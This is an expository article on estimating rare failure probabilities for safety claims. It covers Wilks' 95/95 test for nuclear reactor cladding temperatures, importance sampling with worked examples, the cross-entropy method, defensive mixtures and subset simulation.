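# Estimating rare failures for safety bounds: importance sampling, subset simulation, surrogate models and red teaming

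## What does a 95/95 test by random sampling prove, and when does it become too expensive?

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics and reliability engineering that deals with outcomes too uncommon to turn up in ordinary testing. Engineers use it to estimate the chance that an automated car causes a crash or that a reactor overheats in an accident, and AI researchers have begun to apply the same methods to harmful outputs of language models. The estimate usually has to support a safety claim, so a regulator also wants to know how far off it could be, given the limited number of trials. The simplest approach is crude random sampling, which means running the system, or a model of it, many times under independently drawn conditions and counting every run equally. This works well for failures that happen in a few percent of cases, but failures that happen once in a million cases take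 millions of runs, and most of the field's other methods are designed to need fewer.

### The reactor example

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The metal tubes around the fuel, known as cladding, heat up until emergency cooling takes over. US regulations cap the calculated peak cladding temperature at 2200 °F, about 1204 °C (*Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules). Engineers calculate this temperature with a computer code that solves systems of differential equations. Each run takes a lot of computation, as Alban, Darji and colleagues (2016) point out in *Variance Reduction for Estimating a Failure Probability with Multiple Criteria*, so analysts can do only a limited number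 of runs.

Many inputs to the code are uncertain, including the plant's condition when the pipe breaks and the physical constants in the equations. The analyst describes them with a usage distribution, which specifies how likely different inputs are in the system's real or assumed operation. Each run takes one set of inputs drawn from this distribution and returns a peak temperature. This temperature is the performance score, which measures how close the run came to failure, defined as reaching 2200 °F. The inputs that lead to failure make up the failure region, and the failure probability, p, is the chance that a single draw from the usage distribution lands in that region.

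The 0.95-quantile of the peak temperature is the temperature that 95% of runs stay below. It is below 2200 °F exactly when p is below 5%.

The regulation requires "a high level of probability" that the calculated results stay within the limits, but gives no percentage. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets that level at 95%, and the agency repeats this reading in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in 2026. A second 95% came from statistical practice. Analysts know the distribution of temperatures only through a finite sample of runs, and a lucky sample can make a bad design look good. According to *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, the German company GRS began to account for this error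 with a 95% confidence level, and regulators then started to demand a stated confidence level. The resulting 95/95 criterion requires a demonstration, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of outcomes satisfy the limit.

The 95% probability is the share of outcomes that must satisfy the limit, in the system or at least in the model of it. The 95% confidence means that if fewer than 95% of outcomes satisfied the limit, the test would wrongly pass the design in at most 5% of repeated studies. A design that passes is not necessarily acceptable with probability 95%, because that probability also depends on how likely the design was to be acceptable before the test.

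Even a sound 95/95 result does not limit how hot the worst 5% of cases get. It applies to the code's predictions, so any difference between the code and the reactor needs separate evidence. It also covers only the inputs that the analyst treated as random, which usually do not include the size of the break. Mendizábal Sanz explains that analysts typically search for the most damaging break size and location, fix them, and sample the remaining uncertainties. The NRC proposal would add an optional alternative to the existing rule, in which the 95% standard applies only to breaks up to a threshold size, chosen so that larger ones should occur less than about once in 100,000 reactor-years. For those larger breaks, a nominal calculation without an uncertainty analysis would be enough, and the 2200 °F figure would move into guidance.

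### Where the 59 runs come from

Let q be the true 0.95-quantile, which nobody knows. By the definition of a quantile, one random run falls below q with probability 0.95. If the runs are independent, all N of them fall below q with probability 0.95^N, and only then does the hottest run underestimate q. The hottest run therefore reaches or exceeds q with probability 1 − 0.95^N. Requiring 95% confidence gives

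1 − 0.95^N ≥ 0.95, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

Fifty-nine runs are enough to test a design against the 95/95 criterion. The design passes if the highest of the 59 peak temperatures is below the 2200 °F limit. Counting failures also gives 59 runs, because if the failure probability p were 5% or more, the chance of no failures in 59 runs would be at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

The American statistician Samuel Wilks proved the general result in 1941, in answer to a problem from industrial quality control. In the form that Mendizábal Sanz gives, the share of the distribution below the r-th smallest of N runs follows a beta distribution with parameters r and N − r + 1. The output only has to vary continuously; the temperatures can follow a bell curve, have two humps or have a long tail, because the proof uses only the chance that a run falls on one side of q. An analyst who fitted a bell curve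 to the same 59 results might get a more precise answer, but would then have to justify the curve at its upper end, where there are the fewest data.

The method can also test several limits at once. The same US rule restricts cladding oxidation and hydrogen production, and passing each limit separately at 95/95 does not establish that 95% of runs satisfy all of them together. To test them together, Mendizábal Sanz divides each of a run's results by its limit and uses the largest ratio as the run's score. A run fails when its score exceeds 1, and 59 runs are again enough.

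For a general failure probability p and confidence C, the number of runs without a failure must be at least ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, give 299 runs for the 99/95 standard (99% of outcomes, 95% confidence) and 459 for 99/99. The formula extends to much rarer failures:

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
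|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The number of runs depends much more on how rare the failure is than on the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes roughly 50% more runs, while each tenfold drop in the failure probability takes about ten times as many. This is because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the 95% column is about 3/p. If one run took an hour, a single computer would need two and a half days for 59 runs and about 340 years for three million.

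### Good designs that fail the test

Making no assumption about the distribution's shape has a drawback even at 59 runs, because the highest result usually lies well above the 95th percentile it is used to estimate. Hallee and Metzroth measured this overshoot on a standard normal distribution, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. The 59-run method gave 2.313 on average, which is about 41% too high and close to the 99th percentile. Overestimating is tolerable in safety work, but it means that good designs often fail the test. A design with a true failure probability of 1%, a fifth of what the criterion allows, gets through 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time.

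More runs help, provided the plan allows some failures. OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, a page of documentation for a statistics package, lists several possible 95/95 bounds, including the second-highest of 93 runs, the third-highest of 124 and the fourth-highest of 153. With 93 runs the analyst can tolerate one failure, and the design with a 1% failure probability passes 76% of the time. With 153 runs and three allowed failures, it passes 93% of the time. The protection against bad designs stays at 95% in both cases. Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for a reactor code at Idaho National Laboratory, where the average overshoot fell to 21%. *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, a paper on a loss-of-coolant experiment, proposes some hundreds of runs, on the grounds that the small counts date from the 1990s, when computing was scarce.

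### How the guarantee fails

Wilks' argument requires no assumption about the output, but the draws must be independent and come from the right usage distribution. If the assumed distribution gives too little weight to dangerous starting conditions, the result will be wrong, and more runs will increase the analyst's confidence in it without correcting the error.

Discarding crashed runs weakens the guarantee in a similar way, because simulation codes may well crash more often under extreme conditions. Suppose that 8% of draws lie in the failure region and that the code crashes on half of these and on no others. If the analyst replaces each crashed run with a fresh one, only 4.2% of completed runs show a failure, and the chance of seeing no failures in 59 completed runs rises from 0.7% to 8%. Counting every crash as a failure preserves the guarantee.

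The analyst must also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose an analyst plans 59 runs, sees one failure, and then adds 34 more to reach the 93-run test, which permits one failure. Each test is valid alone, but used in this order they have about a 7.5% chance of passing a design whose failure probability is exactly 5%, so the confidence drops from 95% to about 92.5%.

Repeating the whole study is worse. Each new random seed, the number that starts a computer's random draws, produces a new sample of 59. If the failure probability p is 5%, each attempt has a 4.8% chance of passing. The chance of at least one pass is 39% after ten attempts and 50% after fourteen. An analyst who keeps trying will eventually get a pass for any design with p below 1, and the report of that final attempt would look exactly like an honest one. This can also happen without any intent to deceive. When a design fails,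 its engineers are supposed to improve it and test again, and if the improvement has no real effect, the new test is equivalent to another attempt with a new seed.

### Bounding a failure probability and measuring it

A clean run of tests shows that p is probably below some figure. It does not show what p is, and measuring it costs far more. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by N. For crude random sampling Alban and colleagues give the variance of a single run's outcome, counted as 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, as p(1 − p), so the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the coefficient of variation, which expresses the error as a share of the true value:

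√((1 − p)/(Np)).

If the failure probability p is 10⁻⁴, an analyst expects one failure in 10,000 runs, and the estimate has a coefficient of variation of about 100%. In 37% of such studies, no failure occurs and the estimate is zero. Reducing the coefficient of variation to 10% takes roughly 100/p runs, or a million, and reducing it to 5% takes four million. By Wilks' formula, showing with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁴ takes only about 30,000 runs without a failure, but a system whose true rate is 10⁻⁴ would pass that test one time in twenty. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate of about 3.5 in a million, nearly thirty times lower than the claimed bound.

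Methods intended to reduce this computation differ in what they estimate. Some fix the probability at, say, 95% and estimate the corresponding temperature, which is a quantile, while others fix the limit at 2200 °F and estimate the failure probability. Alban and colleagues describe a move toward estimating failure probabilities in nuclear safety, prompted by ageing plants and by operators running them at higher power. Under the newer framework, the limit can also be random, since cladding does not always fail at the same temperature, and the analyst estimates the probability that the load exceeds what the cladding can bear.

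A safety case needs an upper confidence bound on whichever of the two it uses. This is a figure calculated so that it lies above the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, such as 95%. A small standard error does not guarantee a valid bound. For crude random sampling, the textbook bound given by Alban and colleagues adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to the estimated failure probability, and it is valid only as the number of runs grows large. If no run fails, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero whether there were five runs or 59. Wilks' formula gives a valid bound in that case, but only if the runs are independent, drawn from the usage distribution and equally weighted. Sampling schemes that target failures need different bounds.

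## How does importance sampling measure a rare failure with few runs?

A memory chip contains millions of identical cells, so each cell must have a failure probability of at most about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026, *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*). Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁷ to within 10% would take about a billion crude Monte Carlo runs.

Importance sampling needs fewer runs because the analyst draws inputs from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, under which failures are common. The analyst then weights each failure to correct for the change. Nuclear shielding was the first field to estimate small probabilities this way, around 1950, according to *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995).

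### The estimator

Let f(x) be the probability density of an input x under the usage distribution, and g(x) its density under the proposal. The failure probability p is the integral of f over the failure region F. Multiplying and dividing by g leaves it unchanged:

p = ∫_F f(x) dx = ∫_F [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from g, in which a failure counts as f(x)/g(x) and any other outcome counts as zero. The ratio w(x) = f(x)/g(x) is the importance weight. If an input is a thousand times likelier under the proposal than in use, its failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. In practice the analyst draws N inputs from g, runs the system on each, adds up the weights of the runs that fail, and divides by N:

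p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the failing runs.

Each run contributes p on average, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated studies it averages to the true failure probability for any N. This holds only if the proposal density g is above zero wherever a failure can occur in use (Beck and Zuev, 2015, *Rare Event Simulation*). If g is zero on part of the failure region, the estimate averages to the probability of the remaining part, and the error can't be detected from the draws because none will land in the missing part. The analyst must also be able to compute both densities at every failing draw, which is impossible if the usage distribution exists only as a log of past cases.

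The variance of the estimate is

(M − p²)/N, where M = ∫_F f(x)²/g(x) dx.

M is the second moment, the average squared weight with non-failures counted as zero. The estimate's coefficient of variation is √((M/p² − 1)/N). When the proposal equals the usage distribution, M equals p and the formula reduces to the one for crude random sampling. A better proposal lowers M towards p², its lowest possible value.

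### The ideal proposal

The proposal that achieves this lowest value is the usage distribution restricted to failures, which has density f(x)/p inside the failure region and zero outside. Every draw from it is a failure with weight f(x) divided by f(x)/p, which is p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Beck and Zuev point out that nobody can use this proposal, because its formula contains the unknown p.

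Like the ideal proposal, a good proposal concentrates on the failure region and, within it, favours the failures that are most likely in use. The analyst can approximate the ideal without knowing the failure probability p, because p cancels when comparing two failing inputs. If one is ten times as likely as the other in use, it should be ten times as likely under the proposal.

### A worked example

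Suppose a single input X follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails when X exceeds 4. The failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and crude random sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it with a coefficient of variation of 10%.

Now take as proposal a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 1, but centred at 4. The weight is

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4x).

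About half of the draws exceed 4. A draw just above 4 has a weight of about 0.0003, and a draw at 5 has a weight of about 0.000006. The second moment follows from writing f²/g as w times f and completing the square in the exponent:

M = ∫ e^(8 − 4x) · e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) dx, from 4 to infinity

= e¹⁶ · P(X > 8)

≈ (8.89 × 10⁶) × (6.22 × 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹.

Since p² is about 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, M/p² is about 5.51. A coefficient of variation of 10% then requires (5.51 − 1)/0.01, or about 450 draws, 7,000 times fewer than crude random sampling needs.

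The same calculation for a proposal centred at any point c gives M = e^(c²) · P(X > 4 + c), which shows how much the choice matters:

| Centre of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Draws for a 10% coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (crude random sampling) | 0.003% | 3,200,000 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1,100,000 |

Producing more failures does not necessarily improve the estimate. With the centre at 8, nearly every draw fails, but most are extreme failures that rarely occur in use. The interval from 4 to 4.5 contains 89% of the probability above 4, but this proposal reaches it only about once in 5,000 draws. A sample of 450 draws would miss the interval nine times out of ten, and the estimated failure rate would then be far too low.

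A proposal closer to the ideal can require fewer draws than the 450. Owen's (2018) lecture slides, *Monte Carlo*, list one that starts at the failure threshold and decays exponentially. With a threshold of 4 and a decay rate of 4, a single draw has a coefficient of variation of about 10%. This precision depends on knowing exactly where failure begins, which is rarely possible for a real system.

A proposal also works well only for the quantity it was designed to estimate. In Hesterberg's example, a centred proposal cuts the variance by a factor of 37 when estimating the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326 (about 1%). But using the same weighted draws to estimate the variable's mean gives 1,433 times the variance of crude random sampling.

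### Choosing a proposal

Real systems have many inputs, and the analyst does not know the shape of the failure region. One common approach begins with the most likely failure point, which is the failing input with the highest density under the usage distribution. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, this is the failing point nearest the origin, and an optimisation routine can search for it. Each input at this point may be close to its mean, even when failure is rare. For example, one test problem in Helal and Elvira (2025), *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, is equivalent, with 100 inputs, to a system that fails whenever their sum exceeds 35. At the most likely failure point, every input is 0.35 standard deviations above its mean, yet the failure probability is only 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

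The analyst then centres the proposal on that point. Owen sets the proposal's spread from the curvature of the log density there and recommends a t distribution as safer than a normal one. The t distribution's heavier tails make it less likely to give distant failures too little probability.

Exponential tilting multiplies the density of the usage distribution by e^(tx) and rescales the result so that it integrates to 1. Tilting a standard normal distribution with t = 4 moves its centre to 4, as in the worked example. Tilting an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, lengthens the average wait. Hesterberg chooses t so that the mean of the tilted distribution falls on the edge of the failure region, and finds this close to optimal in many applications. In the example, the best centre is 4.12, but moving there from 4 would reduce M by less than 1%. Tilting works best when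 failure depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, because the importance weight then depends only on that sum and equally severe failures get equal weights.

A third option, used by Buckingham and colleagues, is to keep the centre of the usage distribution and increase its variance, which requires no knowledge of where the failures are. In the worked example, a standard deviation of 4 would reduce the number of draws to about 3,600, which is eight times as many as the centred proposal needs but far fewer than 3.2 million. The method becomes much less effective as the number of inputs grows.

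### The cross-entropy method

Adaptive importance sampling uses early runs to improve the proposal for later ones. Owen describes the cross-entropy method as one of the most popular versions. The analyst picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with any centre, and the method looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For many families, the best member is the one whose mean matches the mean of the failures.

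At first there are usually no failures to match. A thousand draws from the usage distribution would contain a failure of probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ only about 3% of the time. The method therefore starts with an easier threshold and raises it:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, which at the start is the usage distribution, and compute each run's performance score.
2. Keep the runs nearest to failure, for example the top 10%. The score of the last run kept becomes a temporary threshold. If it lies beyond the real threshold, use the real one.
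3. Refit the proposal to the runs kept, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Repeat until the threshold is the real one, and then draw a new batch from the final proposal to estimate p.

With very large batches, the worked example takes three rounds. The top 10% of a standard normal distribution lies above 1.28 and has a mean of 1.75, so the proposal's centre moves to 1.75. The next temporary threshold is 3.04, and the centre moves to 3.32. In the third round, more than 10% of the runs exceed the real threshold of 4, so that threshold applies and the centre moves to 4.23. The final estimate, drawn from this proposal, again needs about 450 draws. Smaller batches would add noise to each step.

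Drawing a new batch in step 4 keeps the estimate unbiased because the proposal is fixed before the batch is drawn. Reusing earlier rounds saves runs, but Owen warns against weighting each round's estimate by its apparent precision, which tends to be correlated with the estimate itself. A round that happens to miss the heavily weighted failures can produce an estimate that is too low and looks more precise than it is.

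### Keeping the weights under control

Many versions of the cross-entropy method refit the spread of the proposal as well as its centre, which can make the estimate worse. In the worked example, the values of X above 4 have a standard deviation of only 0.22, and a normal distribution that narrow falls off faster than the usage distribution. The weights then grow without limit further out, and the variance of the estimate is infinite. Most studies would never reveal this problem, because draws with enormous weights hardly ever occur.

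Hesterberg's remedy is a defensive mixture, which takes a share λ of the draws from the usage distribution f and the rest from the chosen proposal g. The mixture's density, λf(x) + (1 − λ)g(x), is never less than λf(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. He generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Owen gives a bound showing that the variance is at worst about 1/λ times that of crude random sampling with the same total number of draws. This is roughly the variance the analyst would get from the usage draws alone.

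This protection reduces efficiency only slightly when the proposal was already good. With λ = 0.1, the centred proposal in the worked example needs about 510 draws instead of 450. In Hesterberg's experiments on the 1% probability, the mean squared error rose by about 10% with λ = 0.1 and nearly doubled with λ = 0.5, but even with λ = 0.5 it was about 19 times lower than under crude random sampling.

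For very rare failures, though, the cap on the weights is loose. If λ is 0.1, a weight can still be as high as 10, and one failure with that weight among 500 draws would add 0.02 to the estimate, more than 600 times the true rate in the worked example. Failures that only the usage share can produce also appear no more often than they would in crude random sampling.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N, so that the weights add up to 1, can make estimates of rare failures much less accurate. In Hesterberg's experiment without a defensive mixture, it made the mean squared error about 60 times larger, which was worse than crude random sampling. Analysts still have to do it when they know a density only up to a constant factor.

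A common check on the weights is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of draws when all weights are equal and drops towards 1 when a single draw dominates. Owen uses it in estimating the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days, when the average is 18. He first multiplied the average length of every task by four. This gave an effective sample size of only 4.9 from 10,000 draws, and one draw had 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 draws, the effective sample size was about 7,470, and the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times lower than under crude random sampling.

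The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, which Owen notes is untrue in importance sampling. In the worked example, a draw near 1 has a weight of about 55 but contributes nothing to the estimate because it does not fail. If the sums include such draws, a typical study of 450 draws has an effective sample size of only a few, even though its estimate is accurate to about 10%. Summing over only the failing draws gives an effective sample size n_e of about 82. The squared coefficient of variation is then 1/n_e − 1/N, where N is the total number of draws, and this gives the correct 10%.

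A high effective sample size is weaker evidence that an estimate is reliable than a low one is that it is unreliable. Hesterberg notes that when the proposal gives too little probability to part of the failure region, the weights may show no sign of trouble, because the sample may contain no draws from that part.

### Failure regions with several parts

A proposal shaped like a single bell curve can cover only one part of a divided failure region well. Owen applied the cross-entropy method to two independent standard normal variables and counted a failure when either one exceeded 6. After ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the proposal had moved towards one of the two parts, and the estimate was about half the true value. The same procedure worked when failure required both variables to exceed 6, which left only one part.

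The usual solution is a mixture with a component for each part. The analyst computes each draw's weight from the density of the whole mixture, because this gives a lower variance than using only the density of the component that produced the draw. Hesterberg built such a mixture for an electric utility that burned oil only when its other sources fell short and had about a 0.3% chance of running out of oil over a winter. Either one very bad month or a combination of moderately bad ones could cause a shortage. He gave each of the seven possible combinations of three winter months its own tilted component and took half of the draws from the usage distribution. For the shortage probability, this was 55 times as efficient as crude random sampling, compared with 12 times for a design with one tilted component.

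Hesterberg knew in advance how shortages could arise, whereas recent adaptive methods are designed to find the parts of the failure region during sampling. Helal and Elvira's 2025 method, SAIS, runs several normal proposals side by side and assigns each promising draw to the proposal most likely to have produced it, so that each proposal refits to its own neighbourhood. They tested it on a system with a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ and four separate failure regions, only two of which contain a most likely failure point. A competing cross-entropy method with four components found only those two regions, while SAIS found all four. SAIS's typical error was 4.5% with four components and 34% with two.

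Bell curves also fit curved failure regions poorly. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) introduces FAMIS, which passes several bell curves through a normalizing flow, a neural network that bends a simple distribution into a complicated one. The bending is reversible, so the density needed for the weights can still be computed. Training penalizes overlap between the components and takes a share of the draws from a very broad distribution to look for failures elsewhere. That share starts at 30–50% and falls to 5–15%. The final estimate uses 2,000 new draws from the learned mixture alone, so no defensive component caps the weights at that stage.

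On a problem with 100 inputs and a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, FAMIS's estimates had a coefficient of variation of 6%, half that of an earlier method that used a single flow. At the stated settings, FAMIS took about 72,000 runs, including training, while crude random sampling would need roughly 800 million to reach the same coefficient of variation. With 300 inputs, both flow methods had a coefficient of variation of about 13%.

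FAMIS does not require the number of failure regions in advance, but its accuracy can depend heavily on the number of components. In a test with four equally likely regions and a total failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, four components gave errors of 1–3%. Two components gave an error of 51%, which fell only to 38% with 20 times as many draws in each training round. Missing two of the four regions entirely would give an error of 50%. Helal and Elvira call the choice of components straightforward when the number of regions is known, but for a new system that number is usually unknown. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) warns more generally that methods which sample and refit at the same time can give unreliable estimates when the performance score changes rapidly or has several separate peaks.

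## How does subset simulation reach a rare failure in steps?

In subset simulation, the analyst keeps the samples that came closest to failing, generates more samples like them, and repeats this until many of them fail. Unlike importance sampling, this doesn't require a formula for a distribution that covers the failure region, which is hard to write down when nobody knows the region's shape. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced the method in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), where one test case was a five-storey building in an earthquake.

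### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the idea with a fair coin. The probability of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, so an experimenter who kept repeating the 20 flips would rarely see it. But that probability is the product of 20 probabilities of one half, each of which is easy to measure.

For an engineered system, the steps come from the performance score. The analyst picks a series of rising thresholds, the last of which is the real failure threshold. Let F₁ be the set of inputs whose score exceeds the first threshold, F₂ the set that exceeds the second, and so on up to the failure region F_L. Each set lies inside the one before, so

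p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_{L−1}).

The factor P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance that an input beyond the first threshold is also beyond the second. In the earlier example, a standard normal input X causes failure above 4. Of all values of X, 10% exceed 1.28, 10% of those exceed 2.33, 10% of those exceed 3.09, and 10% of those exceed 3.72. Of the values above 3.72, 32% exceed 4. Multiplying these fractions gives the failure probability, 0.1⁴ × 0.32 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

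Estimating the later factors requires samples from the usage distribution restricted to inputs beyond a threshold. Drawing from the whole distribution and keeping only the inputs beyond the threshold would save no draws, since it would take ten million to collect 1,000 values above 3.72.

### Sampling beyond a threshold

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from a distribution by taking random steps, each starting from the previous sample. The version that Au and Beck designed for this problem starts from an input that is already beyond the current threshold. Each step then has three parts:

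1. For each component of the input, such as a load or a wind speed, propose a new value near the current one.
2. Accept the new value if it is at least as likely in use as the current one. If it is less likely, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and otherwise keep the current value.
3. Run the system on the resulting candidate. If its score exceeds the threshold, the candidate becomes the next sample. If it does not, the current input counts again.

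Suppose the threshold is 3.09 and the chain is at 3.2. A proposed value of 3.5 is 0.37 times as likely in use as 3.2, so the chain has a 37% chance of moving there. A proposed value of 3.0 is more likely in use than 3.2, but it lies below the threshold, so the chain stays at 3.2.

These rules preserve the usage distribution beyond the threshold. Proposals to move from 3.5 to 3.2 always succeed, while proposals to move from 3.2 to 3.5 succeed 37% of the time. Samples from the usage distribution are also 37% as common near 3.5 as near 3.2, so the moves in the two directions balance on average. The same is true of every pair of points beyond the threshold, so samples that follow the right distribution before a step still follow it afterwards.

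The older Metropolis algorithm accepts or rejects all components together, so with hundreds of inputs it would reject almost every sizeable step. Handling the components separately avoids this but requires independent inputs, so analysts first transform correlated inputs into independent ones. In a test with 1,000 inputs, Zuev still got accurate estimates for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵, where crude random sampling with the same number of runs had begun to become unreliable.

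### The algorithm

With 1,000 samples per level, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the usage distribution, run the system on each, and rank the runs by performance score.
2. Set the first threshold halfway between the 100th and 101st highest scores, so that 10% of the samples exceed it.
3. Start a Markov chain from each of those 100 samples and take nine steps. The 100 starting points and the 900 new samples form a second batch of 1,000, all beyond the threshold.
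4. Rank the new batch, set the next threshold in the same way, and continue until at least 100 samples in a batch are real failures.
5. Multiply the share of failures in the last batch by 0.1 for every threshold set along the way.

Beck and Zuev point out that the Markov chains in subset simulation produce usable samples without the warm-up period that Markov chains often need, because their starting points already follow the right distribution.

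For a failure probability of one in a million, the algorithm typically sets five intermediate thresholds, and about 10% of the sixth batch fails. The first batch takes 1,000 runs and the other five take 900 each, for a total of 5,500. If the sixth batch contains slightly fewer than 100 failures, the algorithm adds another 900 runs.

Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, give an approximate formula for the error in the ideal case, where the samples behave as if they were independent. With T levels, m samples per level and a share p₀ passing each level, the squared coefficient of variation is

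(T/m) × (1 − p₀)/p₀ = (6/1,000) × 0.9/0.1 = 0.054.

The coefficient of variation is therefore about 23%. Crude random sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match it.

The 10% share is a compromise, because a smaller share means fewer levels but more samples at each level. According to Bect and colleagues, earlier work found any share from 10% to 30% close to optimal. With a share of 1%, the formula implies about three times as many runs for the same accuracy.

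### The effect of correlated samples

In practice, the samples are correlated because each step of a chain starts from the previous sample, and a rejected candidate leaves two identical samples in the batch. Beck and Zuev account for this by multiplying the squared coefficient of variation by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation and is about 3 for well-chosen step sizes. With γ at 3, the error in the one-in-a-million case doubles to about 46%, and bringing it back to 23% would take about 22,000 runs. Even with this correction, they estimate that subset simulation needs about 800 times fewer runs than crude random sampling.

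Very small steps produce near-copies of the current sample, while very large ones mostly produce candidates that get rejected. Zuev suggests making the steps about as wide as the input's spread, or adjusting them until the chains accept 30–50% of candidates.

The advantage over crude random sampling grows as failures become rarer. These are the approximate numbers of runs for a coefficient of variation of 10%, calculated from the two formulas:

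| Failure probability | Crude random sampling | Subset simulation, independent samples | Subset simulation, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 7,600 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 30,000 | 119,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 66,000 | 266,000 |

A single study with only 1,000 samples per level can be far off. Zuev used 9,100 runs on a problem with a true failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ and estimated 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high. The formula with γ = 3 gives a coefficient of variation of about 60% for that study, so an error of that size is typical.

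A recent application to power grids shows a similar doubling of the error. In *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, Liu, Wang and Wang (2025) simulated a short circuit in a small test grid with two wind farms, treating three loads and two wind speeds as random. Their score was a safety margin, the longest short circuit the grid could survive minus the actual duration. With 1,000 samples per level, each study took about 3,700 runs.

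Over 100 repeated studies, the average estimate from subset simulation was 4.89 × 10⁻⁴, close to the 4.80 × 10⁻⁴ from a benchmark of 100,000 crude runs. The coefficient of variation was 33%, about twice the 17% that the ideal formula gives. Crude random sampling with 3,700 runs had a coefficient of variation of 69%, and 22 of its 100 studies found no failures. The lowest estimate from subset simulation was 1.75 × 10⁻⁴, a little over a third of the benchmark.

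The saving here was modest, since crude random sampling would have needed only four or five times as many runs to match the 33%. But each subset simulation study also produced about 489 unstable cases, compared with fewer than two from crude sampling. Liu and colleagues used these cases to identify low demand at one load as the main cause of instability.

### Splitting

Subset simulation descends from splitting, which Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace to Kahn and Harris's work on particle transmission in the 1950s. Suppose one particle in a million gets through a shield, and we divide the shield into six layers that each let through a tenth of the particles reaching them. Whenever a simulated particle enters a new layer, the program replaces it with ten copies, and each copy continues on its own random path. The number of particles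 entering each layer then stays roughly constant. A particle crosses five boundaries between layers on its way out, so each one that gets out counts as 10⁻⁵ of a particle.

Splitting can also replace the Markov chains in subset simulation when the system changes over time. For each run that crosses the threshold, the program keeps the part up to the first crossing and redraws the later random inputs. Beck and Zuev explain that this avoids simulating the first part again, but every copy has the same fixed parameters as the original, so the method cannot account for uncertainty in them.

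Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses its thresholds during the simulation. Some authors use the term for subset simulation itself. In the version for systems that evolve over time, the program starts with a set of simulated paths and records the highest score each one reaches. It discards the path with the lowest maximum, copies one of the others up to the point where it reaches that maximum, and continues the copy with new random inputs. With 1,000 paths and one replaced per round, each round multiplies the estimated failure probability by 0.999, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability takes about 13,800 rounds.

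### Thresholds chosen from the same data

If the analyst fixes the thresholds in advance, the subset simulation estimate is unbiased, as Bect and colleagues note. But good thresholds are hard to guess, so the usual algorithm sets them from the samples it uses to estimate the probability. According to *Rare event probability estimation for groundwater inverse problems* (2024), this makes the estimate slightly too high on average, although the bias becomes negligible compared with the random error as the number of samples grows. An analyst can remove this bias by rerunning the algorithm with the first run's thresholds. Cérou and Guyader proved that, in large samples, thresholds chosen from the data give the same precision as the best fixed ones.

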